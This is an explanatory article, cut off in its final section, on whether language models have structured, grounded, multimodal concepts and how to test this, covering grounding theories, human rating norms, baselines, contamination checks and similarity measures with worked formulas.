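# Do large language models form structured, multimodal representations of meaning, and how would one test it?

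## Human concepts and the representations inside language models

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and give fluent, mostly sensible answers to questions about lemons, but this does not settle whether the models have anything like the concept of a lemon. Psychologists use "concept" to mean a representation of a kind of thing, which a person uses to recognise the thing, draw inferences about it and speak about it. A language model computes patterns of numbers as it turns the text it reads into the text it produces. Researchers want to know whether those patterns serve the same functions as concepts and whether they resemble human concepts, particularly in being built from parts in definite roles and in being connected to sight, taste and touch as well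 as to words.

### What people can do with a concept

A person who has the concept of a lemon can find one in a bowl of fruit, expects it to taste sour, and knows roughly how hard to squeeze it. The word *lemon* gives a listener access to all of this knowledge. According to Lake and Murphy's *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), the predominant view in psychology is that a word's meaning is essentially a pointer into a person's conceptual knowledge, which connects to the world through perception and movement. In their example, Marjorie tells Todd that she cannot come to a reception because of Fred, and then explains that Fred is her dog. Todd knows that dogs need to be walked and fed, so he understands without her mentioning either.

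When concepts combine, they take on roles. A lemon cake tastes of lemon, a lemon tree bears lemons, and a lemon knife would cut them. The hearer uses knowledge of cakes, trees and knives to work out the lemon's role in each phrase. Some features belong only to the combination. In 1988 Gregory Murphy asked people to rate how typical certain features were of 18 adjective-noun phrases and of the separate words. In 15 cases, people rated the feature as more typical of the phrase than of either word. For example, they associate pies more with sliced apples than with apples or sliced things in general. The meaning of a sentence also depends on roles. *The angry dog bit a sleeping snake* and *A sleeping dog bit the angry snake* use the same words but describe different events. A representation is *structured* if putting the same parts in different roles changes its meaning, and some philosophers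 hold that all thought requires such structure.

Researchers also call concepts *flexible*, meaning that context changes which features matter while the concept stays the same. A cook cares about a lemon's sourness and a juggler about its weight, while a painter may want only the yellow. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) uses the example of a pear, which is shaped more like a lightbulb than an orange. Someone looking for food has to group the pear with the orange, but the same person, when told to sort by shape, can ignore that association and put the pear with the lightbulb. Flexibility differs from ambiguity. *Lemon* can also mean a car that keeps breaking down, and a listener who switches to that meaning has switched to a different concept.

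### Perception, action and the semantic hub

Psychologists disagree about the form such knowledge takes. One tradition treats a concept as an *amodal* symbol, an arbitrary token with no trace of the senses in it, like a variable name in a computer program. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou criticized this tradition in 1999. One of his objections, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls the transduction problem, concerns how perceptual experience could turn into arbitrary symbols. Barsalou instead proposed *perceptual symbol systems*, a theory of knowledge that, according to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), emphasizes perceptual experience. In this theory, the concept of a lemon stays tied to the sensory and motor states that came with seeing, squeezing and tasting lemons, and thinking of a lemon partly re-creates those states. Theories of this kind are called *grounded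 cognition*. A concept is *grounded*, in the broad sense, if something besides other words connects it to what it stands for, whether perception, action or some other causal link.

Grounded cognition fits concepts such as *lemon* better than concepts such as *justice*. In *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, Arbib and Cuccio (2026) propose that language is embodied by degrees, rather than either embodied or not. *Grasp* lies near the bodily end. *Justice* lies far from it, because a child who complains about getting the smaller slice of cake still needs many stories and much discussion to understand the word. Even *milk* is mixed, since most children in industrialised countries know it first as the fluid from a certain kind of carton and learn about cows later. The human standard against which a model is compared therefore varies from word to word. A model could come close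 to people on *justice* and remain far from them on *lemon*, and a test that averages over both kinds of word would hide the difference.

Neuroscience offers a more specific account, the *hub-and-spoke* theory. Separate areas of the brain (the spokes) process how a lemon looks, smells and feels. A region towards the front of each temporal lobe (the hub) learns to map between them, and in doing so forms a representation that isn't specific to any one sense. The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which this region gradually deteriorates on both sides. Patients can no longer name an orange and no longer know to peel it before eating, so the loss extends beyond language. Jackson and colleagues describe the hub's role as now well accepted, although much debate remains about the rest of the system.

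They also review an earlier simulation in which Jackson's group built artificial neural networks with seven different layouts but the same number of units and connections. The group trained each network to link the features of made-up objects across three artificial senses. A signal specified which sense the network should answer in, which made nine tasks in all. The researchers then checked whether objects that belonged together across all the senses produced similar internal activity, even when the current task used only some of their features. The best layout had a single hub, more than one layer of processing, and a few shortcut connections between the hub and the senses. Networks whose hubs joined the senses only in pairs did worse. Keeping the task signal in a separate part of the network from the lasting concept also helped. Because the objects were simplified, the result shows what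 sort of network can acquire concepts of this kind, but not what a language model actually learns.

### How a language model represents a word

A language model processes the word *lemon* as numbers. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers, called a *vector*, for each token. These numbers start as arbitrary values, and training then adjusts them.

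The simplest systems stop there. They keep one fixed vector per word, a *static word embedding*, and a popular method of 2013 called Continuous Bag-of-Words shows how such vectors come about. Given the sentence "She squeezed a ___ over the fish", the program averages the vectors of the surrounding words and compares the average with the vector of every word that might fill the gap. Lake and Murphy give the calculation as

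$$\mathrm{sim}(w,C)=w^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c_i\in C}c_i\Big),\qquad P(w\mid C)=\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(w,C)}}{\sum_{w'}e^{\mathrm{sim}(w',C)}}$$

where *C* is the set of context words, each *c* is the vector of one of them, and *w* is the vector of the candidate. The first formula multiplies the candidate's numbers by those of the average, position by position, and adds up the results. The second turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts all the vectors, a little at a time, so that the word that really stood in the gap becomes more probable. Words that fill similar gaps end up with similar vectors. In a version trained on 630 billion words, the nearest neighbours of *umbrella*, apart from its own plural, were *parasol*, *parapluie*, *brolly* and *raincoat*.

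This method gives the fruit and the bad car the same vector, and because averaging ignores word order, it gives the two sentences about the dog and the snake nearly the same vector. Modern language models address both problems with an architecture called the *transformer*. It adds information about word order to the vectors from the look-up table, then passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* brings information from other positions into the vector at each position, and the layer adds its results to the existing vector. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. In "She swims toward the bank", the vector for *bank* initially covers both the river and the financial meanings, and the later hidden states should favour the river.

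In models that write text from left to right, the hidden state at each position can draw only on the text up to that point, so what a researcher can find depends on which position they examine. In "The lemon he bought broke down twice", the hidden state at *lemon* cannot yet reflect the breakdown, but the states from *down* onward can.

The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, and after each prediction an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, or parameters, to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a *base model*. Most chatbots are *instruction-tuned models*, which are trained further to follow requests, often using human judgements of their answers. Developers don't specify what a lemon is during the first stage, so the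 model learns to represent lemons only in ways that help it predict the next token.

The representation of lemons in the hidden state is *distributed*, meaning that it is a pattern of activity over many units rather than a single number. Each unit also helps represent many other things, so researchers cannot look up a concept inside a model. They have to infer it from how close one pattern is to another, from what a second program can predict from the pattern, or from how the output changes when they alter the pattern.

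### Three senses of "multimodal"

Writers on the subject call a model multimodal for quite different reasons, and evidence for one reason often gets taken as evidence for another.

"Multimodal" most often describes what a model accepts as input. A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text and answers in text, while a *text-only model* has had no images, sound or other sensory data in its training. In the usual design, one network turns an image into vectors and a language model works with them. Accepting images shows little about a model's concepts, because a network can connect a word to how a thing looks without connecting it to what the thing is for. Lake and Murphy tested a captioning system that handled ordinary umbrellas well after training on about 2,750 scenes that contained one. When they gave it photographs of frogs and monkeys sheltering from the rain under leaves and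 flowers, its captions were mostly wrong. A separate object recogniser, which could choose from 1,000 labels, typically ranked "umbrella" around 181st. Both systems predate 2020, so these results don't show how current ones would do.

In another sense, a model is multimodal if it uses one representation for a word and its picture. The word *lemon* and a photograph of a lemon would then produce the same internal pattern, or nearly the same, much as the hub theory supposes for the brain. A model could accept both kinds of input and still represent them separately. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, cite evidence that the middle layers of language models place inputs with the same meaning near one another, even across languages or modalities. Measurements would have to establish how near they must be to count as a single representation.

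In the remaining sense, a representation is multimodal if its content includes information about how things look or feel, even if the model learned it entirely from text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples of colour names matched with the codes that computers use to display them, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, did this well. People born blind similarly know a good deal about how animals look from conversation, though less about their colour.

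A system can be multimodal in one sense of the word but not in another. A text-only model that accurately represents how colours relate to each other has perceptual content without visual input. A captioning system may receive visual input but fail to represent the properties that let a leaf serve as an umbrella. When a person with a healthy brain thinks of a lemon, every sense of "multimodal" applies, which is perhaps why people have used one word for all of them.

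### Can text alone give meaning?

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this for more than thirty years. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He illustrated the problem with someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in other Chinese words. Every entry leads to more entries, and the learner never finds out what any of the words mean. Harnad proposed that a system build meaning from the bottom up, first forming *iconic*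 representations, which are copies of what reaches the senses, and then *categorical* ones, which keep only the features that distinguish, say, lemons from limes. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that the names attached to these categories would be the elementary symbols, from which all the others could be composed.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this worry to language models and made it more precise. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and the *communicative intents* that people use them to convey. Those intents concern things outside language, so training data that contains only expressions leaves them out, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of such data is enough to recover them. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps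 a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus can keep up small talk. When the other castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!", and she will take this for a real reply because she gives it a meaning herself. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help her.

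The story makes a claim of principle and a prediction about behaviour, and later models have weakened only the prediction. In 2019 GPT-2, a small model by later standards, answered the bear emergency with "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, as the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They therefore restated the thought experiment with an octopus that nobody ever finds out. The claim of principle survives this change, since perfect replies could still be empty, but no conversation could then count against it. A more formal result by Merrill and colleagues, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, qualifies the claim. A learner can emulate meaning from the assertions in ungrounded text if each expression in the language keeps a constant value, but emulation can become impossible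 to compute if the value shifts with context, as it constantly does in English.

Lake and Murphy object on more practical grounds that word vectors leave out knowledge people need to use words. The vector for *knife* lies near those for *blade* and *sharp*, but these are just more words, and nothing in their vectors would let a system pick up the knife instead of the spoon. A system may also match human similarity judgements closely and still lack this knowledge. In the 1970s psychologists turned people's judgements of similarity between mammals into a map, whose two main dimensions seemed to be size and how predatory the animal was. The map predicted how fast people classified animals, but no one could work out from it which animal is the mid-sized, moderately predatory one. GPT-2 also did badly on Murphy's combinations, ranking the right phrase first for only 7 of the 15 in which people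 had found a feature that belonged to the combination. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this result may not hold for later models. Lake and Murphy did not claim that machines could never do better, and they thought systems that combine language with vision were more promising.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", for instance, although no such thing exists. Their best example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because one pays for it and it gets a letter delivered. No set of examples could have settled this in advance. The concept is defined by its relations to other concepts, such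 as *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*, a view philosophers call *conceptual-role semantics*. If this view is right, text is a reasonable place to look for meaning, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare the task to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a result from the mathematics of dynamical systems: a record of a single changing quantity can sometimes be enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many. These comparisons show that learning meaning from text is possible in principle and that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover, but they don't show how much a given model has recovered. Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others, and they accept that perception would enrich what a model has.

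The standard objection is that relations between concepts do not by themselves determine what the concepts are about. Suppose that colours formed a perfectly even circle. Every colour name could then move a third of the way round and keep the same neighbours, but *red* would stand for a different colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts are equally coherent, and that correspondences between two sets of things are trivially easy to find, so something must tie at least part of the network to the actual world.

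They think that language models can have such a tie. They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that only the *referential* kind, whatever makes a representation be about something in the world, answers Harnad's question. Links to sensory representations don't answer it, because what makes those representations about the world also needs explaining. Following mainstream theories of how brain states come to represent things, they set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about the thing, even if only through a long causal chain, and the system must have acquired the state, by evolution or by learning, because carrying that information was useful. Certain cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions for edges, because edges make them fire and natural selection kept them for that reason. Since these cells have the function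 of detecting edges, they can be wrong, as when one fires and no edge is there. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire because it has no such function.

For a language model, the causal chain runs through people. Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, yet people can think about it because a chain of testimony connects them to it. A language model is one more link in that chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a related argument to Mandelkern and Linzen, who hold that models may inherit reference from the community whose texts they learn from. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière, looking back on their argument in 2026, rely mainly on the later training of chatbots. Trainers reward factually accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is, so this training preserves internal states that track the world. More tentatively,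 they allow that predicting text may sometimes be enough. For example, models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that encode the position on the board and influence the next move.

On their account, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels. They find recent robot systems more interesting, because training that joins seeing, acting and succeeding preserves internal states that help the robot change the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the referential kind of grounding is the relevant one but holds that the problem is still unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 post, asked what distinguishes a language model from a simple industrial controller, whose internal states people also select for guiding successful behaviour.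 The theory can accept some comparisons of this kind, since its authors say explicitly that having states with content is not the same as having a mind or understanding language. Even if they are right, then, that would settle much less than the word *meaning* suggests. As they acknowledge, the model might refer to lemons and have a very thin or very strange concept of them.

According to Xie and Alanwar, Pavlick (2023) argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that objections based on a lack of symbols or grounding are premature until researchers have characterised the models' representations. If grounding is supposed to give concepts a certain structure, researchers can look for that structure in the representations.

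### What each side would count as evidence

| Position | What would support meaning in a model | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Names that rest on categories the system forms from sensory input | Definitions of symbols by other symbols |
| Bender and Koller | Words reliably connected to things outside language; they predict that a system trained on form alone will fail a sensitive enough test | Fluent replies that a human reader can make sense of |
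| Lake and Murphy | Word representations that let a system describe a scene, choose words to suit a goal, follow instructions, understand new combinations and revise its beliefs | Agreement with people on which words are similar |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Internal states related to one another as human concepts are | Facts about the training data or the design of the model |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | States that carry information about the world and that training kept for this reason | Matching structure alone, or a camera or robot body added on |
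| Pavlick | A description of the representations that shows the structure grounding should provide | Thought experiments alone |

Researchers can therefore accept the same finding and still disagree about what it shows. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that the representations of colour words in models trained on text partly mirror a colour space based on human perception. Piantadosi and Hill cite this as evidence that such models' representations have the right relations to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the finding but say that reference also requires a causal link to the world and a history of selection. Lake and Murphy could answer that it again shows only similarity, and Bender and Koller could ask whether the model can pick out the red object on the table.

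## Setting up a test: the claim, the models, the human data and the measure

The question of whether a language model has the concept of a lemon is too vague to test. Experimenters need narrower claims, and each must be one that evidence could count against. Most published work bears on one of the following five claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

1. The information is present. Something in the model's answers or hidden states distinguishes sour fruits from sweet ones. A researcher can ask the model for ratings, or train a *probe*, a simple predictor that reads a property from hidden states. The claim fails if neither method does better on new words than a much simpler system.
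2. The overall arrangement resembles the human one. Lemons lie close to limes, further from bananas and a long way from hammers, and the same holds across hundreds of objects at once. Researchers test this by comparing tables of distances, or by asking people and models which things are alike. The claim fails if the match falls well short of the agreement among people.
3. The model uses the information. If a researcher alters the part of the hidden state that carries sourness, the model should write something different about lemonade and carry on as before about hammers. Only an intervention can test this. One kind is *steering*, which adds a direction to the hidden states.
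4. Words and images share it. The word *lemon* and a photograph of one produce matching internal patterns, and an alteration worked out on words has the same effect when the model is looking at pictures.
5. It combines in roles. The model represents a dog biting a snake differently from a snake biting a dog, and represents "the one that bites" in the same way for animals it has never met in that role. The tests keep the words fixed and exchange the *semantic roles*, the parts that participants play in an event.

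The claims are ordered by ambition, but a later claim does not always depend on the earlier ones. A text-only model cannot meet the fourth claim but might meet the fifth. Evidence for an early claim never establishes a later one. For example, a probe may find information about sourness in a hidden state that the model does not use when it generates text.

### Choosing the models

Text-only models give the cleanest test of what language alone can teach, while testing the fourth claim requires a vision-language model. Comparing the two kinds is hard to do well. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM with its Gemini, treating the earlier model in each pair as text-only. But the models in each pair may also differ in size, training text and later tuning,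 and the companies disclose too little for anyone to separate the effects of these differences from those of visual training. The researchers acknowledge this and call their analysis of visual training a pilot.

The choice between base and instruction-tuned models can matter even more. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models which of two objects was more like a third, and scored their answers against human choices on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.14 in its base version and 0.46 in its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.10 and 0.46. Instruction tuning predicted the score better than anything else they measured, including size. They conclude that tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's, but every score came from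 the models' answers. A base model may represent a crow as more like an owl than like a taxi and still continue the prompt instead of answering it. Comparing the hidden states of the two versions would help show whether tuning changes the representations or only the answers.

A base model is the right choice for testing what a model can learn from predicting text, because instruction tuning adds judgements from people who have sensory experience. Qihui Xu's group notes that these judgements may have affected GPT-3.5 but doubts that they change the study's main findings, partly because the tuning procedure penalises large departures from the original model.

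Researchers can usually see only the answers from a closed model, which a company runs on its own computers. Probing and steering need open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters. Open weights also make a result easier to repeat, because a company can withdraw the version of a closed model that a published result depends on. Closed models have often been the most capable, but a more capable model doesn't necessarily resemble people more closely. Studdiford and colleagues also tested the closed model GPT-5.4, and several open models matched the human choices better than it did, despite scoring much lower on a standard reasoning benchmark.

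### Choosing the words and the human data

Names of objects are convenient to test because people can judge them from pictures, but theories of grounding disagree most about abstract words. If a test mixes the two, a model that can only tell concrete words from abstract ones will still correlate fairly well with human ratings of sight and touch. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Brain-Based Componential Semantic Representation*, had people rate words on 65 attributes, and 57 of these differed reliably between abstract and concrete nouns. Researchers can control for this by computing correlations within each kind of word, or by removing the effect of concreteness statistically. When Qihui Xu and colleagues removed it statistically, the pattern of their results hardly changed. However, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* notes that concreteness ratings may give too much weight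 to vision and too little to smell.

Studies in this field repeatedly use four collections of human judgements. Three are *norms*, published tables of average ratings for many words. Among these, *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) provides sensory and motor ratings, and *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) provides ratings of more general properties. The fourth collection consists of people's choices about objects from a picture collection called THINGS. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers began gathering these choices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

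| Data set | What people saw | What they did | Items | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS choices | Three photographs without labels | Picked the odd one out | 1,854 objects | 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people |
| Lancaster norms | A word | Rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience it through each of six senses, or by acting with each of five parts of the body | 39,707 words | 18 to 19 raters per word, on average |
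| Glasgow norms | A word, sometimes with its sense in brackets | Rated it on nine scales, such as pleasantness, concreteness and size | 5,553 words | About 33 raters per word |
| Binder's attributes | A word and a sentence containing it | Rated from 0 to 6 how far each of 65 kinds of experience applies to it | 535 words | About 29 raters per word |

The THINGS choices show what people notice when nobody tells them what to look for. Zheng and colleagues point out that a tomato might go with a lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because people can throw both. They sampled many such contexts by showing each object alongside many others. For this test, the weakness is that people saw photographs, while a text-only model reads names. Studdiford's group used 128 objects, including *fly*, *mouse* and *tank*, whose names are ambiguous without a photograph. Their models matched people less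 well on words with several meanings.

The Lancaster ratings measure how strongly people experience something through a sense, but not what the experience is like. Lemon and honey could both score high on taste, and the ratings wouldn't show that one is sour. Binder's question about taste, whether a thing has "a characteristic or defining taste", has the same limit. For temperature, his group asked separately about hot and cold and kept the higher rating, so ice and fire could get similar scores. A model could therefore reproduce all these ratings without representing that lemons are sour, and a researcher interested in sourness has to collect ratings of it.

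The norms also come from different groups of raters. The Glasgow raters came from one university community and had an average age of about 22, while the Lancaster raters were Mechanical Turk workers with an average age of about 35. If a model does better on one set than on the other, the difference in raters could be part of the reason. The questions sometimes have to be reworded for models, too. When Qihui Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT models the Lancaster question, "To what extent do you experience" a word, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers changed *you* to *human beings*. The models were then predicting what people would say, whereas the human raters had described their own experience. The comparison is a fair test of the first claim, but it doesn't test whether a model experiences anything.

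### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret without one from a much simpler system for comparison. The usual baseline is a static word embedding, which ignores context. If it does as well as a large language model, the result shows only that the information lies in which words occur together. Studdiford's group found notably high agreement with people in fastText, a static embedding far smaller than any of the language models they tested. But when Binder's group compared similarities between 434 nouns in their ratings with similarities in an older set of vectors derived from text, the two correlated at only 0.31.

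An untrained network, with the same design as the model but random parameters, has learned nothing, so any agreement with people comes from the design or the input. For example, *tennis ball* and *golf ball* share a word, so even a random network will tend to give them similar hidden states. Without this baseline, a researcher may take that similarity as evidence that the model has learned what the phrases mean.

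A model can also match people's choices by separating broad categories. If it distinguishes only animals from vehicles, it will still pick the taxi as the odd one out from a crow, an owl and a taxi. Zheng and colleagues removed this shortcut in a harder test, which used 48 objects, each from a different category. Their best text-derived vectors predicted 49% of people's choices in the ordinary test and 43% in the harder one, where guessing would get 33%.

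### When the answers may be in the training data

All three sets of norms are free to download. Scott's group published theirs as a spreadsheet, and Lynott's group also posted the individual responses. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page offers Binder's ratings with a list of each word's nearest neighbours. Developers train language models on text from the web, so the training data may include the same ratings that a researcher asks a model to produce. Researchers call this *contamination*, and the model's score would then measure memorization of the published ratings.

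Contamination could affect some dimensions more than others. Scott and colleagues list many earlier norms for pleasantness and concreteness, some covering more than 10,000 words, whereas Lynott and colleagues describe theirs as the first to rate action separately for different parts of the body. Qihui Xu's group found that models match people well on properties such as pleasantness and poorly on action, which they attribute to the models' lack of bodily experience. Uneven exposure to published ratings would also widen this gap. No one has shown that it did, and the poor scores on action at least show that the models were not reproducing the whole Lancaster table. The group also tested the models against other published norms and found mostly similar correlations. That is a good check on whether the result depends on one questionnaire, but it cannot rule out contamination, because the other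 norms were public too.

Several checks would be more informative:

- Give the model the column headings and a few rows of the published file, and see whether it continues with the exact decimals.
- Search the training text, for those models whose developers release it.
- Collect new ratings after the model's training has ended, for words or properties that no norms cover.
- Have new people rate some of the old words. A published average reflects accidents of who happened to answer, and a new group will not repeat them. A model that agrees clearly better with the old averages than with equally precise new ones has probably copied.

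Asking for the exact decimals is the easiest of these checks. It can show that a model has seen the file, but a model that fails to reproduce the file may still have learned from it.

### Comparing two arrangements

Hidden states and human ratings share no units. A model may represent *lemon* with thousands of numbers, while the Lancaster norms use eleven. Even two training runs of the same program give different vectors for the same word, because each starts from different random values. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the information lies in how each vector relates to all the others, and that these relations persist from one run to the next.

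*Representational similarity analysis* compares those relations directly. The researcher takes *n* items and computes the distance between every two of them in the human data, which gives *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances. For norms, the ratings can serve as coordinates. *Sensorimotor distance* does this with the Lancaster ratings for some 800 million pairs of concepts. The researcher then computes the same distances in the model and correlates the two lists. Spearman's correlation, the usual choice, considers only the order of the distances. If no distances are tied, it is

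$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{p=1}^{m}\delta_p^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where each δ is the difference between a pair's rank in one list and its rank in the other. In the following invented example, four objects give six pairs, and rank 1 marks the closest pair.

| Pair (invented data) | Rank for people | Rank for the model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon and orange | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Orange and tennis ball | 2 | 3 | 1 |
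| Lemon and tennis ball | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tennis ball and hammer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lemon and hammer | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Orange and hammer | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. This is weak evidence, because three of the 24 ways of attaching the four names to the model's four points, including the correct one, score at least 0.89. One of the wrong ways, which swaps the lemon and the orange, scores a perfect 1. To test a real result, the researcher likewise shuffles the names of the objects many times and counts how often the shuffled names score at least as high as the correct ones. Shuffling the pairs instead would overstate the evidence, because the distances are not independent of one another. Moving the lemon, for example, changes three of the six. With 128 objects there are 8,128 pairs, and a close match across all of them is far less likely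 to happen by chance.

Each layer of a model can give a different arrangement of the words. Picking the layer that best fits the human data and reporting that fit inflates the score, so the researcher should choose the layer with one set of words and test it with another.

Representational similarity analysis can give a perfect score to a model whose ratings are the reverse of people's. Suppose people rate the sourness of a lemon, a grapefruit and an orange as 9, 6 and 2, and a model rates them 1, 4 and 8. The distances between the fruits are 3, 4 and 7 in both cases, so the analysis gives a correlation of 1, although the model rates the orange sourest. The correlation between the ratings themselves is −1. For this reason, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared the ratings one dimension at a time as well as comparing distances. Hidden states have no labelled dimension for sourness, so a researcher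 needs a probe to compare them with people's ratings in this way.

Two arrangements can also match for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Ramidi and Scharp think there is good evidence that many kinds of system share a structure, but they list other possible sources of that structure: the algorithms that produce the vectors, the way human brains process information, and the particular environment on Earth that all the data come from.

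*Procrustes alignment* is an alternative that lays one arrangement on top of the other. It needs both to have the same number of dimensions. Writing *h* for an object's position in the human space and *m* for its position in the model's, the method looks for the rotation *Q*, scale *s* and shift *t* that bring the two sets of points as close together as possible:

$$E=\min_{Q,s,t}\sum_i \lVert h_i-(s\,Q\,m_i+t)\rVert^2,\qquad R^2=1-\frac{E}{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

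The denominator is the spread of the human points around their average. An *R*² of 1 means that the two arrangements coincide, and 0 means that the model's positions predict the human ones no better than putting every object at the centre. Studdiford and colleagues fitted one 30-dimensional space to people's choices and another to each model's, then compared them using this score. Their best open model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, reached 0.49. A rotation in 30 dimensions has 435 adjustable numbers, so even unrelated spaces can score above zero, and shuffling the names again shows by how much. This flexibility probably added little here, since the lowest-scoring model got only 0.03. Across their models, the Procrustes score correlated at 0.97 with representational similarity analysis, so the choice of measure made little difference to the models' ranking.

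### How good could a score be?

People disagree with one another, and no model can agree with all of them. The *noise ceiling* is the best score that any model could reach given this disagreement. For the THINGS choices, Zheng and colleagues estimated it by showing the same triplets to many people. A perfect predictor would always name the most popular answer, so the ceiling is the average share of people who gave that answer:

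$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k p_{tk}$$

*T* is the number of triplets and each *p* is the share of people who chose object *k* in triplet *t*. For 614 triplets, each answered by at least 20 people, the ceiling was 0.673. A model that predicts two thirds of people's choices is therefore doing about as well as possible.

Guessing already gets a third of the choices right, which makes raw percentages flattering. The chance-corrected score takes this into account:

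$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}$$

The best text-derived vectors scored 0.493, which is 73% of the 0.673 ceiling. After correction for chance, their score is (0.493 − 0.333)/(0.673 − 0.333) = 0.47, less than half of what was achievable. The space that Zheng's group fitted to people's choices scored 0.637, or 0.89 after the same correction.

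The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with average human ratings depends on how well two groups of people agree. Scott's group had 55 words rated in two separate lists, and the correlations between the two sets of averages ranged from 0.88 for how much control a word makes people feel to 0.97 for pleasantness. A model that gave the true population averages would correlate with either list at roughly the square root of these figures, 0.94 and 0.98. When Qihui Xu's group tested GPT-4 in 2023, it reached 0.63 for control, well below the limit, and 0.93 for pleasantness, close to it.

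Some published figures for human agreement are too high to serve as a ceiling. Binder and colleagues report a correlation of 0.785 between an individual's ratings of a word and the group's average. But they had first dropped the sessions that agreed poorly with the average, and the average included each remaining rater's own ratings.

Averaging over people raises correlations, because their individual quirks cancel out. If a model correlates at *r* with a typical person, and two people typically correlate at *q* with each other, its correlation with the average of *n* people is about

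$$r_n=r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)q}}$$

With invented values of *r* = 0.4, *q* = 0.3 and *n* = 20, the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.69, although neither the model nor the people have changed. Comparing 0.69 with the 0.3 correlation between two people would make the model look superhuman. Even the like-for-like comparison of 0.4 with 0.3 needs care, because a model trained on the writing of millions of people may give something close to an average answer, and an average resembles each person more than people resemble one another.

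Qihui Xu and colleagues report comparisons with both average human ratings and individual people. For the individual comparisons, they needed pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same words. The Glasgow norms supplied 22,730 such pairs, but the Lancaster norms supplied only 105 for each sense and 196 for each part of the body. The human benchmark is therefore least certain for the sensory and motor ratings, which matter most to the argument about grounding.

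## Asking models which things are alike

A direct way to compare how models and people arrange concepts is to ask both the same question. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person or a model considers three things, such as a crow, an owl and a taxi, and picks the one least like the other two. One answer gives very little information, but several million are enough to place every object on a map of similarity. Researchers can then compare a model's map with the one built from people's choices.

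### From question to map

The 1,854 objects in the THINGS collection form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers sample them at random. The 4.7 million human choices cover about 0.44% of the total. Each object appears in roughly 7,600 of the sampled triplets, but any two objects appear together only about eight times, which is too few to measure their similarity directly. The map therefore estimates their similarity using all the other triplets in which either object appears.

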